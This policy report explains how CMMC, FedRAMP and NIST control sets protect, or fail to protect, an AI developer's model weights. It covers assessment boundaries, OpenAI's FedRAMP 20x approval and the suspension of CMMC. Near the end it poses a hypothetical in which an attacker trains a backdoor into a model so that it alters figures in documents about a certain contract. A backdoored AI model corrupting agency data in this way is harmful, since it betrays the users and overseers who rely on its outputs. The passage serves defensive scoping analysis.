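# CMMC and FedRAMP as threat models for AI developers

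## What threat models and government control sets are

A company that wants to sell an AI model to the United States government must first show that the systems behind the model meet the government's lists of security requirements. Three schemes cover most cases. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses and approves cloud services for the whole government. The Department of Defense (DoD) grades cloud services by impact level, based on the sensitivity of the data they will hold. DoD uses the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to verify that its contractors protect the government information on their own computers. An authorization is the government's decision that a system may handle its data.

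AI developers have an unusual asset to protect, their model weights. These are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone who copies the files can run the model without the developer's permission. CMMC and FedRAMP exist to protect the government's information, but the weights belong to the developer. Whether controls written for government data also protect weights depends largely on which attackers they were designed to stop.

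### Threat models

A threat model specifies what a defender protects, from which attackers, what those attackers can do, and which attackers the defender has left out. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016) describes a form of threat modeling that starts from selected data and models both attacks on that data and its defence. Souppaya and Scarfone wrote the guide for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops security standards for federal systems. When NIST (2016) released the draft for comment, it presented threat modeling as a way for organizations to avoid "relying solely on conventional 'best practice' recommendations". The guide was still a draft in January 2025, when NIST said it planned to finish it.

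For a developer's weights, a short threat model might read like this:

- Asset: every copy of the weights of the company's most capable model, including versions saved during training, copies on the servers that answer customers, and backups.
- Attackers: criminal groups, foreign intelligence services, and employees who work for either.
- Abilities: the attackers can trick staff into giving up passwords, buy software flaws that the vendor does not yet know about, and recruit one engineer with ordinary access. They cannot break modern encryption or recruit two engineers at once.
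- Left out: officials of the developer's own government, and customers who train an imitation on the model's answers.

Each entry imposes a burden on the company. Because the attackers can recruit one engineer, the company needs a rule that two people approve any copy of the weights. Because the asset includes versions saved during training, the research machines need the same protection as the servers that face customers. The exclusions may well be mistakes. Writing the assumptions down makes it possible for a critic to object that a foreign intelligence service can recruit two engineers, or that the developer has no good reason to trust every official in its own government.

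### Controls and control sets

A control is one security requirement that somebody can check. The main catalogue is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), commonly called SP 800-53. It defines security controls as safeguards or countermeasures that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. This means that outsiders cannot read the information, nobody can alter it improperly, and the people who need it can reach it.

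A typical entry, AU-4, requires an organization to set aside enough storage for its audit records, the logs of who did what on a system. The entry leaves a blank for the organization to fill in with how long it will keep the logs. An assessor can then check whether the storage is enough for that period. The catalogue sorts its entries into 20 families, from access control to supply chain risk. Many entries also have enhancements, additions for systems that need more protection than the basic control gives.

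No system has to meet every control in the catalogue, which NIST likens to a toolbox. A control set is a published selection of controls that a system must meet for approval at a given level. NIST publishes its own selections, called baselines, in a companion volume, SP 800-53B.

A control doesn't specify an attacker, but it makes sense only against some attackers, and a reader can often work out which ones. For example, basic multi-factor login requires a user to prove identity in at least two different ways, such as a password together with a fingerprint or a code from a hardware key. SP 800-53 also offers several stronger forms, each worth having only against a more capable attacker.

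| Form of the requirement | What the attacker can do, if the requirement is to matter |
|---|---|
| Two or more factors | Steal or guess a password |
| One factor comes from a separate device | Break into the computer and take the credentials stored there |
| The login resists replay | Record a successful login and send the same messages again |
| The server confirms the request over a second channel, such as a phone call | Sit between the user and the server and make requests in the user's name |

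NIST gives much of the right-hand column in its notes on the enhancements, but the requirement contains only the left-hand column. An assessor who ticks "multi-factor login" has therefore confirmed a defence against whichever attacker the chosen form of login is meant to stop, and may never have discussed that attacker with the developer.

Small changes in a requirement's wording can also change which attackers it stops. DoD holds its contractors to an older edition of NIST SP 800-171. According to the text reproduced in CSF Tools' *03.05.03*, that edition requires multi-factor login for administrators everywhere, but for ordinary users only when they connect over a network. Someone who logs in at an employee's computer with a stolen password may therefore not need a second factor. The newer edition removes the distinction and requires multi-factor login for both kinds of account.

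None of these forms stops an engineer who legitimately holds both factors from stealing. The catalogue does have tools for that case, such as an enhancement that requires two qualified people to approve the deletion of backups. The organization specifies which backups the rule covers. What a control set covers therefore depends on what the catalogue contains, which entries the set includes, and how the blanks in those entries are filled in.

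NIST defines a control's effectiveness as the extent to which the organization has implemented it correctly, it operates as intended, and it produces the desired outcome in meeting the designated requirements. This definition does not mention the attacker. Meeting the requirements is equivalent to stopping the attacker if they came from a good threat model, but a control chosen from a standard list can be fully effective in NIST's sense even if the attacker the developer most fears bypasses it.

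### The three NIST documents

Nearly all the requirements in this field come from SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls that a joint task force from civilian agencies, DoD and the intelligence agencies wrote. The controls are mandatory for federal information systems, including those that a contractor or another organization operates for an agency, which is how they come to apply to commercial cloud services. FedRAMP draws its control sets from the catalogue. National security systems, such as those that handle classified information, follow separate instructions that use the same catalogue.

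The abstract of NIST's control catalogue lists hostile attacks, human errors, natural disasters, structural failures, foreign intelligence entities and privacy risks as threats. The only intelligence services on the list are foreign ones. In August 2025, NIST issued a minor release of the catalogue with several new controls and enhancements.

SP 800-171 instead covers government information on a company's own systems. NIST's current edition is *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024). Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified information that law or policy requires the government and its contractors to protect. Agencies make SP 800-171's requirements binding on companies by putting them into contracts.

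Ross and Pillitteri built the document by starting from the moderate baseline of SP 800-53 and removing controls that were mainly the federal government's responsibility, not directly related to keeping CUI confidential, already covered by other controls, or not applicable. They removed the entire contingency planning family because it concerns availability. That is reasonable if the concern is leaked documents, but the remaining controls would be less helpful to a developer that also fears sabotage of its training runs.

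The document also limits the requirements to components that process, store or transmit CUI, or that protect such components. A company may put those components in an isolated zone and leave the rest of its network unchanged. Ross and Pillitteri present this as an advantage, since isolation can secure the CUI and "avoid increasing the organization's security posture beyond what it requires" for its own purposes. They leave the company to judge what those purposes require. An AI developer could meet every requirement in an isolated zone and keep its weights elsewhere, under whatever protection it chose.

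SP 800-172 adds requirements to SP 800-171 for CUI that belongs to a critical program or a high value asset. The current edition, Revision 3 of *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026), replaced the February 2021 original in May 2026. Of the three documents, it comes closest to a threat model because it addresses a particular opponent, the advanced persistent threat, which NIST describes as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources. *NIST Offers Tools to Help Defend Against State-Sponsored Hackers*, a trade-press article from I-Connect007, explains the term using the example of skilled teams that attack other countries.

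The enhanced requirements cover integrity and availability as well as confidentiality. Unlike the basic requirements, they are optional. Pillitteri and Ross do not expect agencies to select all of them, and leave each agency to choose based on its mission and risk assessment. A contractor that meets "SP 800-172 requirements" may therefore have met many of them or only a few.

### Compliance-defined threat models

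A developer can write its own threat model and use government controls as some of its defences, or it can let the controls stand in for the threat model. In the second case, the threat model is compliance-defined. The developer protects the assets the control set names, which are government information and the machines that handle it, against the attackers the control set was written to address. It considers only the attacker abilities that the selected controls would stop. Everything else is excluded, possibly without anyone at the company having decided to exclude it.

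FedRAMP (2025) suggests that the asset the government wants to protect is customers' data. To get priority for approval, a conversational AI service has to guarantee that it separates and protects this data, and that any model information from training on it stays in the customer's environment unless the customer agrees otherwise. The criteria also call for features such as single sign-on and role-based access, but do not mention theft of the developer's weights. This is weak evidence about FedRAMP as a whole, since the criteria only decide which services get priority, and those services must still go through a security assessment.

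A control set can also protect an asset that it doesn't mention. If the weights sit on a server inside the assessment boundary (the line around the machines, people and data that an assessment covers), they get the same logins, logs and encryption as the government's data. This protection stops at the boundary, and copies of the same weights may exist outside it.

NIST does not recommend treating its catalogue of controls as a threat model. It tells organizations to assess their risks first and use the results to help choose controls, and it encourages them to develop special selections for unusual technologies or threats. A developer that followed this advice would treat the government's list as a minimum. But a company selling to the government usually enters the process at the end, after somebody else has weighed the risks to the government and turned them into a list of controls.

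### Two claims to test

It would be easy to assume from all this that compliance makes developers complacent. That is an empirical claim, and it could be false.

The narrowing claim is that building security around government controls leads a developer to stop covering, or never cover, attackers and assets that its defences would otherwise have included. Evidence for the claim would include a developer's published security plans naming weight theft or disloyal staff before an authorization but not afterwards, the developer citing its authorization as its answer to those threats, or staff moving from defences that no assessor checks to ones that an assessor does. It would count against the claim if a developer kept a separate threat model and paid for protections that no control set requires. A developer whose security was poor before it adopted the controls might even defend against more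 attackers afterwards. A gap between the control set and a good list of attackers does not prove narrowing, because the developer may have filled the gap itself.

Narrowing could plausibly happen even at a conscientious company, because controls that do little still take up engineers' time. DoD seems unsure how many of its requirements do little. In July 2026, it asked contractors which SP 800-171 controls tangibly improve security, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026).

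Some evidence against narrowing comes from the same month, when DoD suspended the next phase of CMMC, including the coming requirement for outside certification. If contractors protected themselves only as far as the scheme required, their security spending should have dropped. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a Redspin survey in which 20.3% of respondents had paused spending on certification, but between 75.4% and 84.4% reported no change in spending, depending on the security technology or activity. This evidence is limited because the duty to meet SP 800-171 remained in force, Redspin has its own certified assessors and so an interest in the result, and the respondents were defense contractors in general.

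According to the visibility claim, an authorization lets assessors and agencies see how well a developer's defences would hold against the attackers that matter. Assessors testing the systems that store model weights would support this claim, as would agencies receiving the full findings and tracking later changes. The claim would be weaker if the authorization boundary excluded those systems or if agencies received little more than a score.

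CMMC currently gives a rather limited view of contractors' compliance. During the suspension, the Department of Defense (DoD), which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025, relies on self-assessments and selected government-led assessments. In a Level 2 self-assessment, contractors check their compliance with the 110 requirements of the older SP 800-171 every three years, enter the result in a DoD database, and affirm each year that they still comply. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that DoD's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants the scheme to depend less on assessments at a single point in time. By late October, the task force reviewing CMMC had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

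More visibility into a system can put its developer at risk. Assessors work from a system security plan, which describes the system's boundary, design and controls. An agency needs that description to judge the defences, but it would also help an official who wanted to access the model weights without the developer's consent.

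## Working out which authorization an AI developer needs

The scheme that applies to an AI developer depends on who the customer is and whose computers hold the government's information. Several schemes can apply to a single model, because a civilian agency, a military command and a missile manufacturer may all want to use it.

| What the developer does | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Sells a cloud service to a civilian agency | FedRAMP certification, then the agency's own authorization |
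| Sells a cloud service to DoD | A DoD provisional authorization at the impact level that suits the data |
| Keeps government information on its own computers under a defense contract | A CMMC status and, if the information is CUI, compliance with the contract clause DFARS 252.204-7012 |
| Sells a cloud service to a defense contractor whose staff enter CUI | FedRAMP Moderate authorization or the equivalent |

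DFARS is the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, DoD's rules for its own purchases.

### Selling to civilian agencies

A developer that offers its model to civilian agencies as a cloud service can go through FedRAMP in two ways. The older route is Rev5, named after the fifth revision of NIST's control catalogue. The provider documents how it meets each control in a FedRAMP baseline. The newer route is FedRAMP 20x, which the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, announced in March 2025. A 20x provider shows that it meets a set of Key Security Indicators, using automated evidence where possible. FedRAMP first ran 20x as a pilot, then made it widely available with its 2026 rules, according to FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services*.

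On May 4, 2026, FedRAMP replaced "authorization" with "certification" across its marketplace, the public list of approved services, and replaced the Low, Moderate and High levels with classes A to D. Moderate is now Class C. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that FedRAMP dropped "authorization" to stop people confusing its approval with an agency's Authorization to Operate. Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Compliance 2026* says FedRAMP adopted the classes to keep people from mistaking its levels for DoD's impact levels. DoD's rules and most companies still use the old names.

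Before an agency can use a FedRAMP-certified service, an official at that agency must read the evidence, decide whether the service suits the agency's own system, and sign an authorization. A developer can therefore hold a FedRAMP certification and still have few federal customers.

In August 2025, FedRAMP started moving some AI services to the front of the queue. FedRAMP acted on recommendations from its board and from the Chief Information Officers Council, a group of agencies' technology heads. It limited priority to conversational AI that federal workers would use routinely. Besides the login features and the guarantee of data separation described earlier, a service had to meet three conditions:

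- At least five of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act wanted it, or the council had specifically recommended it.
- Agencies could buy it through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of contracts with terms agreed in advance.
- The provider could meet the requirements for 20x within two months of acceptance.

In return, the provider could submit its evidence at any time and got extra help from FedRAMP before and after approval. The conditions favour companies that already have a federal sales operation.

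In June 2026, ChatGPT Enterprise was still the only service on the list. This is weak evidence that no other developer had qualified, because FedRAMP had probably stopped updating the page. The entry still described approval at the Low level "by early November" as a plan.

### OpenAI's 20x approval

OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, 2026, that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform, which software developers use to call its models, had received FedRAMP 20x Moderate authorization. OpenAI's staff had implemented the security indicators, collected and validated evidence, and gone through several review cycles. Agencies could use models up to GPT-5.5, then the company's most powerful, and OpenAI promised access to Codex, its coding agent, "soon". It put the supporting evidence in an online portal so that each agency could review the same package.

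The dates of this approval conflict. FedRAMP's marketplace lists the service as certified as of January 9, 2026, more than three months before OpenAI's announcement. January 9 is unlikely to be the date of the Moderate approval, because FedRAMP (2026) reports that the Moderate pilot began on November 18, 2025, and produced its first authorizations on March 6, 2026.

Most likely, OpenAI got its Low approval on January 9, about two months later than planned, and FedRAMP later raised the level on the same entry without changing the date. OpenAI does list both Low and Moderate for these products. If so, the Moderate approval came between March 6 and April 27. This is an inference, because FedRAMP has not explained the January date.

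The same entry lists the service under the "Program" path rather than the "Agency" path, and lists one agency letter authorizing its use. The count includes both first authorizations and later reuse by other agencies. One letter is few for a service that got priority because at least five large agencies wanted it, though the count may be out of date.

OpenAI sells the approved service as a separate version of its products. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* lists what government customers get and what they don't:

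- The API offers all the flagship GPT models in the commercial API, along with the models from Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity program. It lacks the models for images, real-time conversation, speech, transcription and life science.
- In a web browser, ChatGPT has only its chat mode. The desktop version adds Codex and automations.
- Web search uses pages that OpenAI has already indexed and stored, so the results may be out of date.
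- Customers must send API requests to a separate government address. If a government account sends a request to the commercial address, it gets an error.
- iPhone users must sign in through a browser.

Customers who move from the commercial version also leave their uploaded files behind, although OpenAI can copy eligible conversations.

These gaps mostly inconvenience agencies, but the separation matters for the security of the weights. OpenAI says it runs the government version with additional access restrictions. It also offers the same flagship models commercially, so copies of the same weights presumably run in the commercial environment too, where those restrictions don't apply.

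### Selling to the Department of Defense

DoD builds on FedRAMP when it buys cloud services for itself. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the department's computing, issues a provisional authorization at an impact level. It bases the authorization on the provider's FedRAMP assessment and adds DoD requirements at the higher levels, according to *Quiet Convergence*, a blog post by the compliance vendor InfusionPoints.

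At the lowest level, IL2, the FedRAMP approval is enough. A May 2025 list from the DoD Cyber Exchange, the department's public site for security guidance, has a standing entry granting IL2 to Moderate services in the FedRAMP marketplace. DoD published that version before FedRAMP had approved any service at Moderate through 20x, so it doesn't settle whether a 20x service qualifies.

A service can be on the DoD list without being authorized for military use. In the same version, the signature service DocuSign had a provisional authorization at IL4, while Exiger's federal cloud was listed at IL4 with permission only for testing and the note "Not Authorized for Operational Use". A developer that advertises an "IL4 listing" could have either status.

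The provisional authorization also resembles a FedRAMP certification in that the customer, here the part of DoD that wants the service, still has to accept the risk of using it for a particular mission. The assumptions about attackers behind each impact level are a separate matter from who issues the authorization. A developer should settle the level before it starts collecting evidence.

### Getting approval or using an approved host

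A developer can obtain an authorization itself or offer its model inside a cloud that already has one, such as GovCloud, the part of Amazon Web Services (AWS) built for government work. OpenAI does both. The table below draws on OpenAI's announcement and on a product-by-product status table it publishes for government buyers.

| Product | Scheme and level | Route | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
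| ChatGPT Enterprise, government version | FedRAMP 20x Low and Moderate | OpenAI's own approval | Moderate announced April 27, 2026 | OpenAI, OpenAI |
| OpenAI API, government version | FedRAMP 20x Low and Moderate | OpenAI's own approval | Moderate announced April 27, 2026 | OpenAI, OpenAI |
| OpenAI API in AWS GovCloud | FedRAMP Low to High; IL5 | Authorized host | Undated | OpenAI |
| Codex in AWS GovCloud | FedRAMP Low to High; IL5 | Authorized host | Undated | OpenAI |
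| ChatGPT Gov | No level listed | Customer runs it on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service | Undated | OpenAI |

A buyer can look up services from Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta in the FedRAMP marketplace. The buyer should also search for the clouds that host their models, because a developer without its own entry may still serve agencies through one of those clouds.

The hosted products are authorized at higher levels, so a DoD office with IL5 data can use OpenAI's models through GovCloud but not through OpenAI's own government service. Hosting also saves the developer much of the work, since the host's data centers, networks and staff procedures have already been assessed. In return, the developer gives up some control over the product. OpenAI's status table lists the API and Codex as available through GovCloud, and an agency that wants the ChatGPT interface has to use OpenAI's own service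 or run ChatGPT Gov itself.

When another company hosts a model, its machines probably hold a copy of the weights. The developer then depends on the host's defences and staff. If the host is better at security than the developer, that copy may be the safest one.

When a developer sells its model through a host, an agency that relies on the host's approval sees evidence about the host and may learn very little about how the developer protects the machines it trained the model on. A developer could sell this way to the most sensitive unclassified parts of DoD without any assessor having examined its research network. When OpenAI went through FedRAMP 20x itself, agencies at least got evidence about systems that OpenAI operates.

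### Holding defense information under a contract

CMMC applies when a company keeps DoD's unclassified information on its own systems. It does not cover classified systems. Suppose DoD hires an AI developer to adapt a model for aircraft maintenance and sends the developer repair manuals marked as CUI. The computers that hold the manuals fall under CMMC, whatever approvals the developer's cloud service has.

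The CMMC level a developer needs depends on the information it handles. Federal contract information, which is any nonpublic information that a company receives or produces under a government contract, requires Level 1 and its 15 basic requirements. CUI requires Level 2, which covers the older SP 800-171. For some contracts, DoD planned to require Level 3, which adds 24 requirements from SP 800-172. The same rules apply to subcontractors, so a developer that works for a large defense company can need a CMMC status even if it never deals with DoD directly.

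The duty to protect CUI comes from clause 252.204-7012, which requires contractors to follow SP 800-171 and to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. DoD created CMMC to check whether contractors were doing what they had already promised.

The rollout of CMMC's compliance checks has been troubled. DoD established the program through a final rule, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), published on October 15 of that year. A second rule, published in the Federal Register (2025) on September 10, added CMMC to the department's purchasing rules. The Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) described how the department planned to introduce the requirements in four phases over three years. Phase 1 began on November 10, 2025, and relied mainly on self-assessment. Phase 2, due on November 10, 2026, would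 have required many contractors with CUI to get a certificate from an outside assessor before they could win a contract.

Assessors were unlikely to keep up with demand. By June 2026, they had issued about 1,600 Level 2 certificates, according to PreVeil (2026), a company that sells compliance software to defense contractors. PreVeil expected 100,000 contractors to need an assessment within three years. The 105 assessment firms then authorized would each have had to complete more than 300 a year.

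DoD suspended Phase 2 of CMMC on July 13, 2026. Its chief information officer issued one memorandum, "Removing Barriers to Defense Industrial Base Expansion" (Holland & Knight, 2026), and the under secretary for acquisition signed another to carry out the suspension. The second memorandum's aim was "reduced regulations and process", according to Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements*. In its announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, 2026), DoD blamed CMMC for driving innovative companies out of defense work. Small suppliers had made the same complaint to Reuters (2026), citing costs in the hundreds of thousands of dollars and long waits for audits.

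The cost figures support the complaint but at most part of the remedy. According to MeriTalk, DoD cited government estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. On those numbers, removing the outside assessment would leave about two thirds of the cost. Actual quotes vary widely. The head of a five-person company told a House subcommittee in November that he had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, assessment and any necessary fixes.

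The Cyber AB, which accredits CMMC's assessors, argued that self-assessment had already failed among defense contractors and that nothing could replace third-party verification. It has an obvious stake in the outcome. Still, a company that assesses itself has a reason to be lenient, and CMMC was supposed to fix that problem.

On September 3, John Tenaglia, who heads DoD's contracting policy office, issued a class deviation, a temporary departure from the normal purchasing rules, to carry out the suspension. MeriTalk reports that it directs contracting officers to remove third-party assessment requirements from current contracts and open solicitations. By then, the department was reviewing more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments. Over half of the respondents favoured a pause and some reform.

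*Kirsten Davies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the task force reviewing the scheme had 60 days to gather evidence and another 15 to report, and that the chief information officer hoped to publish the result. The task force's short- and medium-term steps became public in October. At the House hearing on November 18, a witness told the subcommittee that the task force had concluded that clearer marking of CUI was the best way to reduce the number of companies that bear these costs, according to MeriTalk.

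Better marking could matter to an AI developer as much as any change to the assessments. If DoD marked only the sensitive pages of those repair manuals, the developer might be able to keep most of its work outside Level 2. It would then have fewer duties, even though its weights would be just as valuable to a thief.

Phase 2 did not take effect on its original start date, November 10, and the pause was still in force at the time of the hearing. Contractors still have the underlying duties, which McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) lists as complying with clause 252.204-7012, meeting the requirements of SP 800-171, posting scores in DoD's database and reporting incidents. A contractor may adopt the newer edition of SP 800-171 but must fill any gaps between it and the older edition.

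McGuireWoods also warns that the False Claims Act still applies. Under that law, the government can sue a company that knowingly makes false statements to get paid. A developer that posts an inflated score and collects on a defense contract could be sued even if no assessor ever visits. The threat of a lawsuit gives contractors a reason to report their scores honestly, although it works only if someone discovers the false scores.

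Some companies will need an outside certificate anyway. The Cyber AB says Level 2 certification remains available to contractors that want it, according to Secureframe (2026), another compliance vendor. Large contractors can require certification from the companies they do business with. In the Redspin survey mentioned earlier, only 23.3% of prime contractors said they were relaxing the Phase 2 requirements for their subcontractors, and 39.5% had not decided, MeriTalk reported.

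Outsiders cannot easily find out an AI developer's CMMC status. The Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program (CMMC) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) confirms that DoD does not publish a list of companies that have assessed themselves or received certificates. DoD purchasing officials can look up a company's status, and the company can print proof to show its business partners. Anyone else has to rely on the developer's own account. FedRAMP's marketplace is much more open, although its dates are confusing.

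### Serving defense contractors

A developer can come under DoD's rules without a defense contract of its own. If an engineer at a missile manufacturer pastes CUI into a chatbot, the manufacturer has stored DoD's information with an outside cloud provider. Clause 252.204-7012 requires the manufacturer to ensure that the provider meets security requirements equivalent to the FedRAMP Moderate baseline. Encrypting the CUI first doesn't remove the requirement, because DoD treats encrypted CUI as CUI.

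The provider can satisfy the clause with a FedRAMP Moderate or High authorization. Otherwise it needs an outside assessment showing that it complies with the whole Moderate baseline, as Crowell & Moring's *No Longer Cloudy* (2024) explains. This option helps a provider that cannot find an agency to sponsor it through FedRAMP, according to ExecutiveGov. It is still demanding. PreVeil, which took this route, says it meets all 325 Moderate controls with no items left to fix later.

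The clause also requires the contractor to ensure that its provider will report incidents, preserve evidence and give DoD access for forensic analysis, according to AWS's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement*. An AI developer would need to accept those terms before inviting defense contractors to use its service for CUI.

It is unclear whether a 20x approval satisfies the clause, and OpenAI's government service depends on the answer. The wording of DoD's July 2026 guidance seems to favour OpenAI, because it allows contractors to use a "FedRAMP-Moderate-authorized service provider" and OpenAI has a Moderate authorization. FedRAMP's position also favours OpenAI. Elevate Consult reports that FedRAMP dropped the idea of a separate label for 20x services and said that any FedRAMP certification meets statutory and regulatory requirements.

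Matt Travis, the chief executive of the Cyber AB, disagreed. "It is not recognized," he told an audience of contractors before the July suspension, in remarks that PreVeil published. He said assessors would accept only approvals based on the fourth or fifth edition of NIST's catalogue. PreVeil competes for these customers with an equivalency assessment of its own, so it had a reason to publicize the remark, but it quoted him directly.

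DoD's older guidance could support Travis's reading. Its December 2023 memorandum on equivalency accepts providers authorized "under the existing FedRAMP process", in the words of National Law Review's *Department of Defense Clarifies FedRAMP Equivalency Standard*. FedRAMP did not announce 20x until 2025, so a lawyer could argue either that "existing" means whichever process FedRAMP is running at the time or that DoD approved only the process it knew. A more substantive doubt is that the clause requires security equivalent to a baseline of controls, while a 20x provider demonstrates its security through indicators. A contractor may struggle to show from that evidence that the provider meets each control.

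DoD decides this, and its July guidance does not address 20x. FedRAMP can explain what its certification means, but it does not enforce defense contracts. Travis speaks for the assessors, and DoD has paused its requirement that contractors hire them. During the pause, the contractor must judge for itself whether it complies and affirm its compliance each year. A false affirmation can lead to liability under the False Claims Act.

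A cautious contractor would therefore keep CUI out of OpenAI's government service until DoD confirms in writing that it accepts FedRAMP 20x authorization for CUI. The contractor could use OpenAI's models in AWS GovCloud, where OpenAI lists FedRAMP High, after checking that AWS's authorization covers the service it plans to use.

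## Drawing the assessment boundary

Before a company applies any control, it has to decide which machines, people and data the controls will cover. Under both CMMC and FedRAMP, the company draws this boundary itself, following the scheme's rules. Anything outside the boundary does not count as an asset in the assessment, however valuable it is to the company.

In its CMMC rule, the Department of Defense (DoD) defines an asset as an item of value to stakeholders, and gives software, data and intellectual property as examples. Model weights fit this definition. But when DoD decides what an assessment covers, it sorts assets only by their relation to government information.

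### The five CMMC categories

A contractor preparing for Level 2 puts each of its assets into one of five categories.

| Category | What belongs in it | What the assessment covers |
|---|---|---|
| CUI assets | Assets that process, store or transmit CUI | All Level 2 requirements |
| Security protection assets | Assets that provide security functions to the assessed area | The requirements relevant to those functions |
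| Contractor risk managed assets | Assets that could hold CUI but that company policy keeps free of it | The system security plan, plus a limited check if something raises questions |
| Specialized assets | Equipment that can hold CUI but that nobody can fully secure, such as factory machinery, test equipment and government-owned devices | The system security plan |
| Out-of-scope assets | Assets that cannot hold CUI and do not protect assets that do | Nothing |

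For the first four categories, the contractor must inventory the assets, describe in its system security plan how it treats them, and show them on a network diagram. Out-of-scope assets need no paperwork, but the contractor must be ready to explain why they cannot hold CUI.

Security protection assets extend the boundary beyond the machines that hold CUI. The Department of Defense's *CMMC Scoping Guide Level 2* (2024) gives examples that include network administrators, the software that collects security logs, and security operations centers, where staff watch for intrusions. A login server that controls who can open CUI files is therefore in scope even if it holds no CUI.

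A contractor risk managed asset might be an office laptop that shares a network with the CUI machines but whose user has orders not to open CUI on it. If the security plan documents the laptop well enough, the assessor normally doesn't check it. If something raises questions, the assessor may make only a limited check, which must not materially add to the length or cost of the assessment. When DoD introduced this category and the one for specialized assets, Crowell & Moring's *CMMC 2.0 Scoping Guidance Limits the Scope of Cybersecurity Assessments* (2021) pointed out that they could shrink an assessment. Level 3 is stricter, treating contractor risk managed assets as CUI assets and holding specialized assets to all Level 3 requirements.

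A laptop can also be out of scope even when its user reads CUI on it. DoD allows this if the laptop only displays a remote machine's screen and sends back keystrokes and mouse movements. An attacker who controlled the laptop could still record the screen and type as the user. The arrangement has the benefit of keeping CUI files off the laptop, but it also means the company doesn't have to show that the laptop is secure.

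### FedRAMP's scope rule

FedRAMP starts from the government's data too, but it also asks what could harm that data. Under FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), a provider must include every information resource that is likely to handle federal customer data, or likely to affect the data's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definitions in FedRAMP (2026) determine how far this reaches:

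- Federal customer data is whatever an agency or its users upload, store or otherwise supply to the service. It excludes account information, usage statistics and similar records that the provider generates.
- An information resource can be hardware, software or code, and it can also be an employee or a company policy.
- To handle data is to do anything at all with it, including processing it.
- "Likely" means "a reasonable degree of probability based on context".

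A machine that never touches agency data can fall inside FedRAMP's assessment boundary because an attacker could use it to corrupt the data. CMMC Level 2 has no equally general test. It covers such a machine if the machine provides security functions or the contractor has failed to separate it from CUI.

FedRAMP widened the test for harm while drafting the rule. In January 2025, it proposed to cover resources that "directly impact" federal information. By April, FedRAMP's *RFC-0005 Minimum Assessment Scope Standard* (2025) had replaced "directly" with "likely".

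FedRAMP later narrowed the data that the test covers. The April draft used the government's general definition of federal information, which includes information created for the government and so would have covered the answers a model writes for an agency. The 2026 definition covers only what the agency supplies. A model's answer probably counts once an agency employee saves it in the service, but a provider could argue otherwise.

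The 2026 rule has applied to new 20x certifications since July 4, 2026, and will apply to new Rev5 certifications from January 1, 2027. Providers that already hold either certification must also follow the rule from January 1, 2027, with a grace period that ends at their next independent assessment.

FedRAMP excludes software that a provider delivers for an agency to install and run on its own systems, so some copies of a model can fall outside it. If a developer gave an agency a copy of its weights to run in the agency's own cloud account, FedRAMP would assess the cloud but not the model, and the agency would be responsible for the rest.

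Whether an AI service needs FedRAMP certification depends on how an agency uses it as well as on the product. According to FedRAMP guidance, an agency needs a certified service to use an AI coding assistant on restricted code, but not on public code. Federal employees can therefore use a developer's commercial service for some work without bringing that service into FedRAMP.

Under FedRAMP's 2026 rules, the provider decides what the assessment covers and documents its decision for agencies. Schellman, a firm that sells security assessments, describes the rules as "handing scoping authority" to the provider. FedRAMP and agencies can challenge the scope, but they start from the provider's account of its own systems. OpenAI shares its assessment scope with agencies, but the public cannot see it.

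### Where an AI developer's assets fall

The serving system, meaning the servers that run the model for customers, is the easiest case. When a federal employee submits a document, the server uses the weights to process it. The copy of the weights on those servers is therefore part of the software that handles federal customer data, which puts it inside the FedRAMP boundary whether or not tampering is a concern. For the same reason, a server that runs a model on CUI in a defense contractor's own system is a CUI asset.

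Safety classifiers, the smaller programs that screen prompts and answers for dangerous content, normally run alongside the model and read the same text, so they fall inside both the CMMC and FedRAMP boundaries for the same reason as the model. This applies whether a classifier looks for leaked passwords or for questions about nerve agents.

FedRAMP's test for harm becomes important for systems outside the serving system, such as a training cluster that never handles federal data. Suppose an attacker breaks into the cluster and trains a backdoor into the next model, a hidden behaviour that changes the figures whenever a document mentions a certain contract. Once the developer copies the new weights to its government servers, the model corrupts agency files even though all the logins, logs and encryption there work properly.

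On a literal reading, then, the training cluster belongs inside the boundary. The master copy of the weights does too, because anyone who can replace that file can change what the government servers run. The same reasoning applies to research code that shapes the training of a model agencies will use.

A developer has a reasonable argument for leaving out the systems that produce its weights. The rule covers resources that are likely to affect federal data, not everything that might, which would include almost anything in a software company. Providers already use software from many suppliers without assessing every supplier's offices. The developer could treat new weights the same way, testing them on arrival and assessing only what happens afterwards.

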